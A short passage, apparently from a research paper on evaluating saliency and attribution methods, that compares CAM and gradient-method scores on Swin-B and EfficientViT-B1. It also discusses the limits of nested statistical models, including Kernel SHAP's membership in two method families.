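The family × backbone term is just as important. On Swin-B, CAM methods average 1.00 and gradient methods 0.70, but on EfficientViT-B1, CAM methods average 0.57 and gradient methods 0.86. A single family effect would average these results into a small CAM advantage that matches neither backbone. When this term is large, researchers should report family differences separately for each type of backbone.

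Nested models treat the tested methods as a sample of their family, but researchers usually pick the popular ones. With only two CAM methods, the analysis relies on the assumption that CAM methods vary about as much as other methods do, which the scores on ViT-B/16 make doubtful. Kernel SHAP does not fit the nesting because it belongs to two families. A multiple-membership model can split its weight between SHAP and the linear surrogates, but someone has to choose the split. When a family does well, these models also cannot show whether the cause is its formula, the layer it reads or a metric that happens to resemble it.
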